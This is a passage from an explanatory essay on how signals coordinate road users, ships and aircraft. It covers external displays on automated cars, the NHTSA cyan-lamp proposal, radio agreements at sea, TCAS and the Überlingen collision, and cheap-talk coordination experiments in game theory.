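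Ye and colleagues attribute the longer waits to the effort of combining several messages. People's ratings of their mental workload followed the same pattern. Displays on far-lane cars also drew people's eyes away from the near-lane cars, which they would meet first. When neither lane's cars had a display, 17% of the time people spent looking at cars went to those in the far lane. When only the far-lane cars had displays, this rose to 27% for instructing displays and 34% for describing ones.

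The researchers measured danger by *post-encroachment time*, the time between a person leaving a car's path and the car reaching that spot. They counted anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. In the near lane, this margin averaged 2.6 seconds without displays, 1.7 to 2.0 seconds with a display in one lane, and 1.2 to 1.9 seconds with displays in both. Margins shrank even when people waited longer, so haste at the kerb can't fully explain the extra risk.

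The odds of a conflict in the near lane were about five times higher when the far car had misled someone. This suggests that the researchers' definition of misleading captures something dangerous, even though it is based only on looking and waiting.

On the conflict measure, which tracks near misses, however, descriptions were no safer than instructions. With a display only in the near lane, the average margin was 1.7 seconds for descriptions and 1.8 for instructions. The smallest margin, 1.2 seconds, came with a describing display in the near lane and an instructing one in the far lane, although that combination misled only 9% of people when the far car yielded. The evidence against "Walk" is therefore mainly where people looked and how long they waited, and the conflict measure doesn't clearly support it.

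People nevertheless preferred the instructing displays, rating them more useful and more satisfying. This is understandable, since "Walk" saves them from having to decide what "Braking" implies. But on a road with several lanes, making that decision includes checking the other cars. People who said they trusted displays more also had more serious conflicts in the near lane, while those who said they understood displays better had fewer. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with overreliance being part of the problem.

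Participants were all between 20 and 28, and 41 of the 45 were postgraduates. They moved through the scene with a handheld controller, and the cars were slow. Children or older people might look and wait differently, so the percentages are best used to compare the displays.

A well-equipped automated car could avoid some of these errors by checking the next lane before showing "Walk", as a careful driver checks a mirror before waving. But it still couldn't make another driver stop, and its maker would take on the responsibility that the English court did not impose on the bus driver. A "Braking" display would describe only the car's own action, which the car can control.

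### When several people read one signal

A driver can wave at a particular person, but everyone nearby can see a light on a car, so different kinds of road user need to understand it. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 40 people take the part of a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist in virtual reality. Pedestrians walked, drivers used a steering wheel and pedals, and cyclists rode a stationary bicycle.

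The automated car either had no display or had a band of light on all four sides that blinked when the car was going to yield. In some scenes, the participant and the car were nearly alone on the road, while others added people standing around or someone whose path crossed the participant's.

In all three roles, people felt safer with the light, trusted the car more, found the system more useful and reported less mental effort. Only the benefit for usability ratings depended on the role or the amount of distraction. Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design could serve all three groups. The results are evidence against fitting a car with a separate display for each kind of road user, which would soon clutter it.

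The study's results don't show that one light works well when several people read it at the same moment. Each participant had one role at a time, and the automated car always yielded to them, so the light was never meant for someone else and never came on without the car stopping. The study therefore couldn't have detected the kind of overreliance that appeared when a car's yielding light failed.

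In one of the scenes, the participant, a human driver on the right and an automated car opposite all want to turn left at a junction with no signs or traffic lights. Under German rules each has to wait for another, so nobody can go. The automated car then breaks the deadlock by blinking a light to signal that it will yield. The participant can see this, but with lights on all four sides of the car, so could the human driver on the right. If both took it as their turn to go, they could collide, even though both had read the light correctly.

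The light can't show whom it is for. Suppose someone at such a junction thinks there is a 25% chance that the car will yield to them, a 25% chance that it will yield to somebody else, and a 50% chance that it won't yield. The light comes on 90% of the time when the car yields to anyone and 5% of the time when it doesn't. After seeing the light, the person can be 95% sure that the car is yielding, but only 47% sure that it is yielding to them.

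Che and colleagues' robot avoided this problem by sending vibrations to one person's device. That works in a building where the robot's operator can hand out devices, but strangers on the road may not carry one. A car may do better to position itself so that only one person has room to go, and use the light to reinforce what its motion already shows.

The pedestrian scene had the same hazard as the wave. The automated car in the near lane stopped for the participant, but the human drivers in the far lane did not. The light was accurate about the automated car, but it made people feel safer about a road where other cars kept moving.

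### Lamps that show only that the car is driving itself

Regulators have so far favoured signals that convey even less. In October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed letting automated vehicles carry lamps that show only that the vehicle is driving itself. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October. According to Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, the lamps would be optional, and a driverless car without them would remain legal. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that the proposal also covers trucks.

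The draft leaves manufacturers little freedom in how the lamps work:

- They are cyan, burn steadily and all switch on and off together.
- They come on only when the automated system is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road, and go off as soon as someone is.
- A vehicle has one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, all at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground.
- Manufacturers may not add further cyan lights along the body.

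NHTSA will take comments for 30 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register, and then decide whether to make the rule final.

The United Nations rules on vehicles, which many countries outside the United States apply, may move in a similar direction. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working draft from an international group of lighting experts, proposes standards for blue-green lamps at the front, rear and sides that would come on automatically whenever the automated system was driving. The rules cover the lamps "if fitted", and the draft tentatively allows for prohibiting their use. It sets separate brightness levels for day and night, but does not settle how to define day and night or whether a lamp could be on the roof.

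Potter traces the American proposal to Mercedes-Benz, which tested turquoise lights in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Potter also reports that China is studying lamps that identify automated vehicles. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch report in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that Waymo has tried a display in a rooftop dome on its cars, and that most publicly documented automated vehicles in China seem to have no dedicated display.

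A lamp of this kind is easy to keep accurate because it shows only the car's current state. A pedestrian who sees it knows not to look for a nod from whoever is in the driver's seat, and another driver knows that a wave will probably get no response.

But the lamp doesn't show intent, because it stays lit whether the car is about to stop or drive on. Among automated cars, its likelihood ratio for yielding is therefore 1. It could still change what people expect if automated cars behaved differently from human drivers. Suppose automated cars gave way at 80% of crossings and human drivers at 40%. Someone who had learned this from experience could reasonably be 80% sure that a car with the lamp would give way, but they would be relying on the record of automated cars in general.

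Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications to find out whether research on external displays is converging. They found that researchers agree on a core of simple visual cues that make a vehicle's intent clear, but still disagree about whether displays are necessary and how to build them. The reviewers considered pooling the results statistically but decided the studies were too different, because measures with the same name often meant different things.

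They describe a funnel in which researchers explore many ideas, companies deploy a few, and regulators permit a minimal set. The cyan lamp fits the narrow end, but it isn't really a product of the agreement among researchers, who converged on cues that show what a car will do. The lamp shows only what is driving it. Regulators' caution may be the better explanation, since if they approved a yielding light, they would also have to deal with cars that showed it and then didn't stop.

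The choice of colour could also confuse pedestrians. Researchers have often used cyan for yielding lights, including the band that Lee and colleagues tested, and Colley and colleagues cite evidence that a slow cyan pulse works well. If the proposed lamps become common, steady cyan will mean that a car is driving itself, and pedestrians would have to distinguish it from pulsing cyan, perhaps at a distance and in poor light. The American draft would largely prevent this confusion by banning additional cyan lights, but manufacturers that wanted a yielding light would then need another colour, and pedestrians would have to learn what it meant.

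## Radio talk between ships and collision alerts between aircraft

The collision rules for ships are less ambiguous than a wave or a headlight flash. Under the 1972 international regulations (COLREGs), two ships under power that meet head-on both turn to starboard (their right) and pass port side to port side. If their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way. The other, called the stand-on ship, keeps its course and speed so that the first can steer around it. Bozzi, a lecturer at Deakin Law School in Australia, notes that Rule 17 permits the stand-on ship to act once the other is clearly not giving way, and that lawyers read this permission as a duty.

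A ship also has a legal duty to make its manoeuvres legible. Rule 8, which Portreath Harbour reproduces, requires a change of course or speed to be big enough for another ship to notice by eye or on radar. After three minutes, a ship at 15 knots is only about 120 metres off its old track if it turned by 5 degrees, but about 900 metres off if it turned by 40 degrees.

Ships also use a few sound signals to supplement the cues from their motion. Under Rule 34, ships in sight of each other give one short blast when turning to starboard, two when turning to port and three when running their engines astern. Five or more rapid blasts mean that the sender doesn't understand the other ship's intentions or doubts that the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision. A ship gives the first three signals only while it is manoeuvring, so anyone who hears them can soon check them against its motion.

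### Agreeing by radio

Officers can also call each other on VHF, a short-range voice radio, and agree how to pass. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2022) warns against this in *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2*. Investigators have found that in a significant number of collisions, at least one ship had been using the radio to try to avoid the other.

At night, in fog or with several ships nearby, it can be hard to know who has answered a call. The speakers may also misunderstand each other, even when both seem fluent. In one case, published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog. One called for a "red to red" passing, which is port to port because ships carry a red light to port and a green one to starboard. The other officer acknowledged the words, but the caller, whose English was poor, had meant green to green. Neither ship properly monitored the other's movements after the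 call, and they collided.

Talking also takes time. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each get a nautical mile closer during a two-minute conversation. Talking takes attention away from the radar too, and in 1995 an English judge found that a radio conversation had very probably contributed to a collision in this way. He called any attempt to agree by VHF on how to pass "fraught with the danger of misunderstanding".

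Finally, the officers may agree on something that the rules forbid. Before a collision in open sea that the agency dates to 2014, the officers of a bulk carrier and a container ship relied on the radio alone and negotiated a manoeuvre contrary to the COLREGs. They also spoke in a language other than English, the working language of both ships, so an officer taking over the watch on one of them couldn't follow what they had arranged.

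### An agreement with the wrong ship

A case published in 2006 shows how these problems can combine. Two ships were approaching each other, and an officer on one of them agreed by radio to pass starboard to starboard, but the person who answered was on a third ship. The agreement also required a turn that the COLREGs didn't allow. The two ships turned towards each other, and by the time both crews realized this, the ships were too close for last-minute action to work.

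The agency adds that, even though the officer was talking to the wrong ship, the ships would have passed clear if the agreement had followed the rules. This is because, as in Lewis's signalling game, either convention works if both sides follow it. Both ships could safely turn to port, but the rules already specify starboard. An agreement to turn to port replaces a convention that every ship should know with one that only the speakers know.

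Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of ships turn to starboard when nobody has called them, and that a radio agreement reaches the right ship and means the same to both officers 95% of the time. An officer who follows the rule faces a 2% chance that the other ship does something else. If the officer agrees to turn to port instead, that chance rises to about 5%, even if everyone keeps their agreements. An agreement to turn to starboard could lower the 2% when it reaches the right ship, and does little harm when it doesn't, apart from the time it takes.

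An agreement that departs from the rules is worthwhile only if it is more reliable than the rules. This may be true in a narrow channel where a large ship can't turn as the other ship expects, but it is unlikely in open water with two ships and plenty of room.

Most commercial ships now also carry AIS, a transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity, position and course. This makes it easier to call the right ship by name, but the agency still discourages negotiating by radio. Some vessels don't carry AIS or have switched it off, others broadcast faulty data, and crews can still misunderstand each other even when they know which ship they are talking to.

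### How two aircraft agree on up and down

Airliners have a system that reaches such agreements automatically, called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It can order a crew to climb or descend but not to turn. The general name for such systems is ACAS.

1. About once a second, each aircraft's unit sends a query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From the replies it works out their distance, altitude and rate of approach.
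2. It divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time left until the aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds are left. If the aircraft are still going to pass too close at about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb".
3. To choose between up and down, the unit first checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice. If so, it normally takes the opposite.
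4. If no message has arrived, the unit calculates where a climb and a descent would each take its own aircraft. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
5. It then sends its choice to the other unit every second, in the form of a restriction. A unit that has chosen to climb sends a message that limits the other to descending.

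Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, so the other receives its message in time. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher Mode S address, a permanent identification number, switches to the opposite direction. This rule is arbitrary, but both units apply it, so they don't need to negotiate.

Collision alerts between aircraft avoid most of the problems with radio talk between ships. Each message carries an address, so an aircraft can't coordinate with the wrong one. There are very few possible messages, and the exchange takes about a second.

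Pilots still have to understand the advisory. An earlier version of TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell a crew to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster. The current version announces "level off, level off" instead, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization.

The system also depends on a working transponder. In 2006, a business jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil without its crew noticing. The unit on an oncoming Boeing 737 therefore couldn't detect the jet, and neither crew got a warning. The aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

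### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

TCAS coordinates two units, but a crew may also be getting instructions from a controller on the ground. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations and was busy with a delayed aircraft landing at Friedrichshafen. He didn't know that maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar.

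The timeline below is based on the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The distances come from the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit, and some are interpolated between readings.

| Time (UTC) | Nautical miles apart | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both units announce "traffic, traffic". |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
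| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | As he finishes, the Tupolev begins to descend. Its unit orders a climb, and the Boeing's unit orders a descent. |
| 21:34:59 | 6.5 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats his instruction. |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | The Boeing's unit orders a faster descent. |
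| 21:35:13 | 3.7 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to the right. It is ahead to the left. |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent. The controller doesn't notice. |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | The Tupolev's unit orders a faster climb. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on board died. Both units had worked as designed. The Boeing was 25 to 50 feet lower, so its pilot got the order to descend and began to do so within about two seconds.

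The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have been more than 1,000 feet apart.

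When two units issue complementary advisories, one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A crew that does the opposite of its advisory is dangerous because it moves in the same direction as the other aircraft if the other crew obeys. BFU found that the Tupolev crew's decision didn't take this into account. The mistake is easy to make because, according to EUROCONTROL, both crews get an advisory in only about 16% of encounters, while only one crew gets one in 80%.

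The controller's second instruction probably made matters worse. The BFU thinks it ended the crew's discussion and that the pilots took it as further confirmation. But it was hardly new evidence, since it came from the same person looking at the same radar, and he repeated himself only because nobody had acknowledged the first instruction.

The crews also couldn't easily check the signals against the other aircraft's motion, because they were closing at more than 700 knots on a moonless night. The Tupolev crew had the Boeing in sight but couldn't reliably judge its altitude or path in the dark. At about the time of the second instruction, their navigator did say the Boeing would pass beneath them. That was a reason to stop descending, but nobody acted on it.

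### Which instruction should prevail

Several rules already covered such a conflict, but they contradicted each other. A technical document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, told pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but ICAO's operating procedures let them use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also said that pilots must follow an advisory even if it conflicted with a controller's clearance. A European leaflet gave the advisory priority over a controller's instruction, but it wasn't binding on either airline.

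The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an American account of the accident, reports that both crews were following procedures from their own training. This seems right for the Boeing's crew, whose manual warned them never to manoeuvre against an advisory. It is less clear for the Tupolev's crew, whose manual called the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision but also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. Once the controller's instruction conflicted with the advisory, the crew couldn't comply with both passages. They had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator, and neither pilot had ever followed a real advisory.

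BFU argues that a TCAS advisory should always take priority, because it appears only when the controller's separation has already failed and there is no time to discuss it. Another reason is that the collision would still have happened if every crew had put the controller first. The controller had given the Boeing's crew no instruction about altitude, so they had no conflicting instructions to choose between and would have followed their TCAS unit down. A rule that put TCAS first would have sent the Tupolev up. When two signals conflict, an agent should follow the one that also directs the other party, even if the other signal is just as accurate.

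The same reasoning holds at sea, where the COLREGs apply to both ships but a radio agreement applies only to those who heard and understood it.

ICAO's procedures, as summarized in *ACAS: Guidance for Controllers*, now require pilots to follow the advisory immediately unless this would endanger the aircraft, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Some alarms still take priority over TCAS, such as a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, since a pilot can't follow an order to descend if there is no room below.

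A priority rule only works if people know when to apply it. Controllers already had a rule against redirecting a crew that had reported an advisory, but the Zurich controller didn't know an advisory had been issued. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. When the Boeing's crew did report it, both pilots began speaking at once, and the controller was dealing with the third aircraft on another frequency.

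BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not have to wait for a pilot to report them. But *TCAS RA Reversal* reports the objection that even a few seconds' delay could leave a controller looking at an order that TCAS has since reversed. An automatic report is probably safest if controllers use it only as a reason to stop giving instructions, because that is the right response whichever direction the advisory gives.

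### A protocol that checks whether crews obey

The TCAS units could in principle have saved the two aircraft by swapping their instructions, telling the Boeing to climb because the Tupolev was already descending. The version in use, 7.0, could make this swap only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. The aircraft also had to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and the calculation had to predict more separation after the swap than before it.

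These conditions kept the units from changing their orders too often, which would have made pilots trust them less. But the conditions worked badly when two aircraft descended side by side. The Tupolev had started down first and seems to have got slightly below the Boeing. The Boeing's unit then ordered a faster descent, and when the pilot obeyed, the vertical gap shrank. BFU concludes that the conditions for a reversal weren't met. The aircraft needed a reversal because they were staying so close in altitude, but this also prevented the units from ordering one.

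The same problem arose in incidents other than Überlingen. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. In the years after 2000, analysts counted 12 incidents involving the weakness in the reversal logic, eight of them in Europe.

The tie-breaking rule made the logic harder to repair. In a coordinated encounter, the aircraft with the lower Mode S address controls the choice of direction. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) explains that, because of this, an earlier proposal could have improved the logic in only half of the relevant cases, so the project set out to design a better one. At Überlingen the Tupolev had the lower address, so its unit controlled the choice while its crew was disobeying that unit.

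The result was version 7.1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which evaluated it, lists the reversal logic as the first of two potential safety problems it was meant to correct. The software now detects when two aircraft are chasing each other up or down. It also monitors whether each is complying with its advisory, and can reverse both advisories if one isn't. In a case like Überlingen, it would tell the crew that was descending against its advisory to keep descending, and the other crew to climb. *TCAS II version 7.1* notes that crews don't have to do anything differently.

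Version 7.0 mostly worked on the assumption that the crew would follow an advisory. Version 7.1 also checks the aircraft's motion and changes the advisory if the motion doesn't match it. Many pedestrians failed to make this kind of check when a car showed its yielding light but kept going.

A reversal is also risky because the disobedient crew may start following its original advisory just as the units swap, and both aircraft would again be moving in the same direction. The units can reverse only once in an encounter, so they couldn't correct this. It is better for crews to follow the first advisory, with the reversal as a last resort.

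Change has also been slow. In January 2017, more than 14 years after the collision, version 7.1 became the only version to meet ICAO's standards. Version 7.0 is still legal on many aircraft in the United States. Europe approved a newer system, ACAS Xa, in March 2025. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, the new system produces fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals and can coordinate with existing units, which matters because thousands of aircraft will keep the old system for years.

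### The case for voice radio

Spoken communication is still necessary, because controllers use it all day to keep aircraft apart and TCAS is only a backup for when this fails. Even at Überlingen, a conversation might have prevented the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning about the two aircraft just over two minutes before they hit. He tried to telephone Zurich, but couldn't get through because of the maintenance work and a fault in the backup system. A spoken warning at that point could have left enough time to move either aircraft before TCAS intervened.

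Voice also has advantages at sea. An officer can explain that the ship has lost its steering, or ask what another ship is doing, which no combination of blasts can express. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepts that VHF is important for safety, and that officers sometimes use it to avoid collisions, for example in waters where ships take on local pilots. It also notes that one channel is reserved worldwide for safety messages between ships. In its advice for crowded waters, *Recommended best practice for respectful and safe operation in shared spaces*, the agency tells people to answer radio calls promptly and signal manoeuvres early.

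The agency's cases show convincingly how a conversation over voice radio can cause a collision, but not how often one prevents it, because investigators study collisions and rarely see the conversations that worked. Officers may also be more likely to call when a situation already looks dangerous, in which case radio use would be common before collisions even if it usually helped. Measuring the effect of radio would require comparing similar close encounters with and without a call, including those that ended safely.

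They do support a narrower rule, which is that a ship should send messages that remain useful even if the wrong ship answers, such as "I am turning to starboard, as the rules require" or "my engine has failed". A proposal like "Let's pass starboard to starboard" may be dangerous in that case.

Under American rules for inland waters, one short blast means "I intend to leave you on my port side", and the other ship answers with the same signal if it agrees. The ships may agree by radio instead and skip the whistle. If they can't agree by radio, they must exchange whistle signals, and those prevail.

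## Messages before the move in laboratory games

When officers on two ships agree to pass port to port, both want to keep the agreement because neither wants a collision. Two business partners who promise each other to work hard may want to break their promises, because each would gain if only the other did the work. Both kinds of promise are cheap talk, so a listener has to consider what the speaker would gain by breaking them. Economists study such promises with games in which players can announce a move before making it. The economists set the payoffs, so they know roughly what each player would gain by lying or telling the truth.

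### Two tests for a stated intention

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) propose two tests for a statement such as "I'm going to do X". It is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to do X once the listener believes it. It is *self-signalling* if only a speaker who plans to do X wants the listener to believe it.

In the simplest example, Susan and Roberto are leaving work in separate cars and want to eat together. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the station. Each cell of the table gives Susan's payoff, then Roberto's.

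| | Roberto: 1 | Roberto: 2 | Roberto: 3 | Roberto: station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan: 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Susan: 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Susan: 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Susan: station | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The message "I'm off to restaurant 2" passes both tests. If Roberto believes Susan, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going to restaurant 1, she wouldn't want him to believe the message. This is a game of *pure coordination*, because the players' interests never conflict.

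A convention could also help them meet. If everyone in town knows that people who have lost each other meet at the station, Susan and Roberto get 1 each. On average, they would do just as well by guessing among the three good restaurants, where they would meet one time in three. With a message, they get 3 each. Radio agreements at sea improved less on the existing convention, because it was already good.

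In the *battle of the sexes*, the players want to be together but disagree about where. Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight.

| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| Pat: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pat: fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

"I'm going to the opera" passes both tests here too, as long as only Pat speaks. If Chris says "I'm going to the fight" at the same moment, each statement is credible on its own, but the two players still haven't agreed on where to go. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping to the same side as they try to pass each other.

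The game theorist Robert Aumann described a harder case in 1990. Artemis and Calliope can each hunt stag or rabbits. It takes both of them to catch a stag, but either can catch rabbits alone. A rabbit hunter does slightly better if the other is not also hunting rabbits.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says "I'll hunt stag". If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from keeping her word and 8 from breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too, so she still wants Calliope to believe her. Artemis would send the message whatever she planned, so it is not self-signalling and has a likelihood ratio of 1. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt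 stag conveys no information.

Hunting stag is also risky for Calliope. If *p* is the chance that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope gets 9*p* on average from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/8. If she started with *p* at 50%, she would need a message with a likelihood ratio above 7 to make stag the better choice.

Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still do much to help the two hunters coordinate. Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that the argument's strength depends on when Artemis decides what to hunt. Aumann's objection is compelling if she decides before she speaks, but less clearly so if she speaks first. In that case she may expect Calliope to believe her, which would make hunting the stag her own best choice.

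The two business partners are playing a *prisoner's dilemma*, where no such reply is available. Each does better by slacking, whatever the other does, so the message "I'll work hard" fails both tests.

### One speaker or two

*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) compared how people played the game with no messages, a message from one player, and simultaneous messages from both. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) made the same comparison in a game much like the stag hunt. Each player chose between a safe option that paid 800 whatever the other player did and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option was therefore worth choosing only for a player who was more than 80% sure that the other would choose it too.

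The table gives the results as reported in two later reviews, *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) and *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010). The reviews give different rates for the first game without messages.

| Messages | Battle of the sexes: players chose the same place | Stag-hunt type: both chose the risky option |
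|---|---|---|
| None | 41% or 48% | 0% |
| From one player | 95% | 53% |
| From both, one round | 55% | 91% |
| From both, three rounds | 63% | Not tested |

In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different meeting places, but both would rather meet at either one than not meet. When only one player can speak, that player settles the choice, almost always in their own favour. When both can speak, each is tempted to name their own favourite, which leaves the choice unsettled. Players could also stay silent, and 27% did so when both were allowed to speak. This may have helped, since a silent player leaves the choice to the other.

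In the stag hunt, both players already know which outcome is best, but each doubts that the other will take the risk. A message from one player reassures only the listener, because the speaker doesn't know whether the listener believed it. When both players send messages, each hears the other promise to take the risk. Crawford calls this function of talk reassurance and distinguishes it from symmetry-breaking.

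More talk helps in the battle of the sexes, but Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that it can never produce complete coordination if there is even a little conflict. In his model, the players announce plans until they name the same place, and then they go there. If they run out of rounds, they choose as if they had never spoken. With Pat and Chris's payoffs, they would meet 44% of the time without talking, 62% of the time after one round of messages, and at most 67% of the time however long they talked. Coordination stays incomplete because each can hold out for their own favourite, and holding out is less risky when more rounds remain. If the favourite were worth 3 instead of 2, the limit would fall to 50%. Crawford considers the experimental results very close to Farrell's predictions.

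An outsider's suggestion can sometimes replace messages between players. Crawford describes an experiment in which the organizers publicly made a non-binding recommendation of one of several equally good and fair outcomes. Coordination rose from 40% to 98%. When they recommended an outcome that favoured one player, only 16% of pairs followed it. The collision rules at sea are a similar public suggestion, and they probably work better because every ship is sometimes the one that has to give way.

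### Speaking before or after the choice

The 1992 game doesn't quite test Aumann's argument, because a player who chooses the safe option gets 800 whatever the other player does and so gains nothing by misleading them. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) repeated that game and added a second, in which a player who chooses the safe option gets more if the other chooses the risky one. Messages from both players raised coordination on the best outcome from 2% to 70% in the first game. In the second game, coordination on the best outcome reached only 19% with messages.

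People in the second game announced the risky option 81% of the time, close to the 85% in the first. But after both players had announced it, they chose it only 50% of the time, compared with 96% in the first game. So people trusted the same message less when the sender could gain by lying, much as Aumann argued.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a very different result when only one player sent a message. He ran ten-round sessions in Barcelona with 252 people, who changed partners between rounds. In each pair, one person marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose the stag or rabbits. (He labelled the two options A and B.) Each player got 90 if both chose the stag and 70 if both chose rabbits. If only one chose the stag, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other got 80.

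Both players chose the stag 86% of the time, compared with 16% when there were no messages. The size of the possible loss made little difference. To test Farrell's suggestion, Charness then had senders choose their move before writing the message, which still reached the other player before that player chose. He tried this order only in the middle version, where both players chose the stag 38% of the time, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% without messages.

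He also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people kept their word merely because they had put it in writing. The next table shows how informative the announcements were, calculated from his counts. "Cooperative" means choosing the stag or, in the prisoner's dilemma, the option that is better for both players together.

| | Stag hunt, message first | Stag hunt, choice first | Prisoner's dilemma, message first |
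|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who made the cooperative choice | 91% | 47% | 10% |
| Share of them who announced it | 99% | 99% | 78% |
| Share of other senders who announced it anyway | 63% | 66% | 79% |
| Likelihood ratio of the announcement | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Pairs in which both cooperated | 86% | 38% | 2% |

Aumann was nearly right that the message gives a listener no information about the sender's choice. About two-thirds of the senders who chose rabbits announced the stag, whether they wrote the message before or after choosing. The message worked mainly by changing the sender's own plan. The order affected what senders chose, and when they wrote the message first, 91% went on to choose the stag, presumably because they expected the listener to believe them.

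Some of these figures are imprecise because only 30 senders chose rabbits after speaking first, and only nine cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Results also varied between groups when the choice came first. In one group of six, players chose the stag after only 7% of messages announcing it, and in another they chose it after every such message. A cautious statistical test that treats each group as a single observation detects a difference between the two orders, but does not detect one between choosing first and having no messages.

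Charness also tried the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, with one speaker instead of two, and 84% of pairs reached the best outcome. So the payoffs alone can't explain why talk worked so poorly in the earlier experiment. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust a handwritten note more than one on a computer, or that participants in the two experiments may have expected different things of their partners.

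Ellingsen and Östling review two further experiments on the stag hunt. Duffy and Feltovich (2002) found that a message from one player raised coordination on the best outcome from 61% to 84%. Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005) found rates of 52% with one speaker and 34% with two, the reverse of the 1992 result. Messages generally help in this kind of game, but whether two speakers do better than one is less certain.

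### Players who think a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling offer a theory of why a message can work even when it isn't self-signalling. They assume that people meeting a game for the first time think only a few steps ahead:

- A level-0 player picks a move at random and honestly announces it. Such players may exist only in other people's imagination.
- A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0, and so believes what they say.
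- A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1, a level-3 player that everyone else is level 2, and so on.

Players above level 0 choose whatever pays best given these beliefs, and tell the truth if a lie would gain them nothing.

Without messages, a level-1 player in Aumann's game expects 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits, so they hunt rabbits. A level-2 player expects this and hunts rabbits too, as do players at all higher levels.

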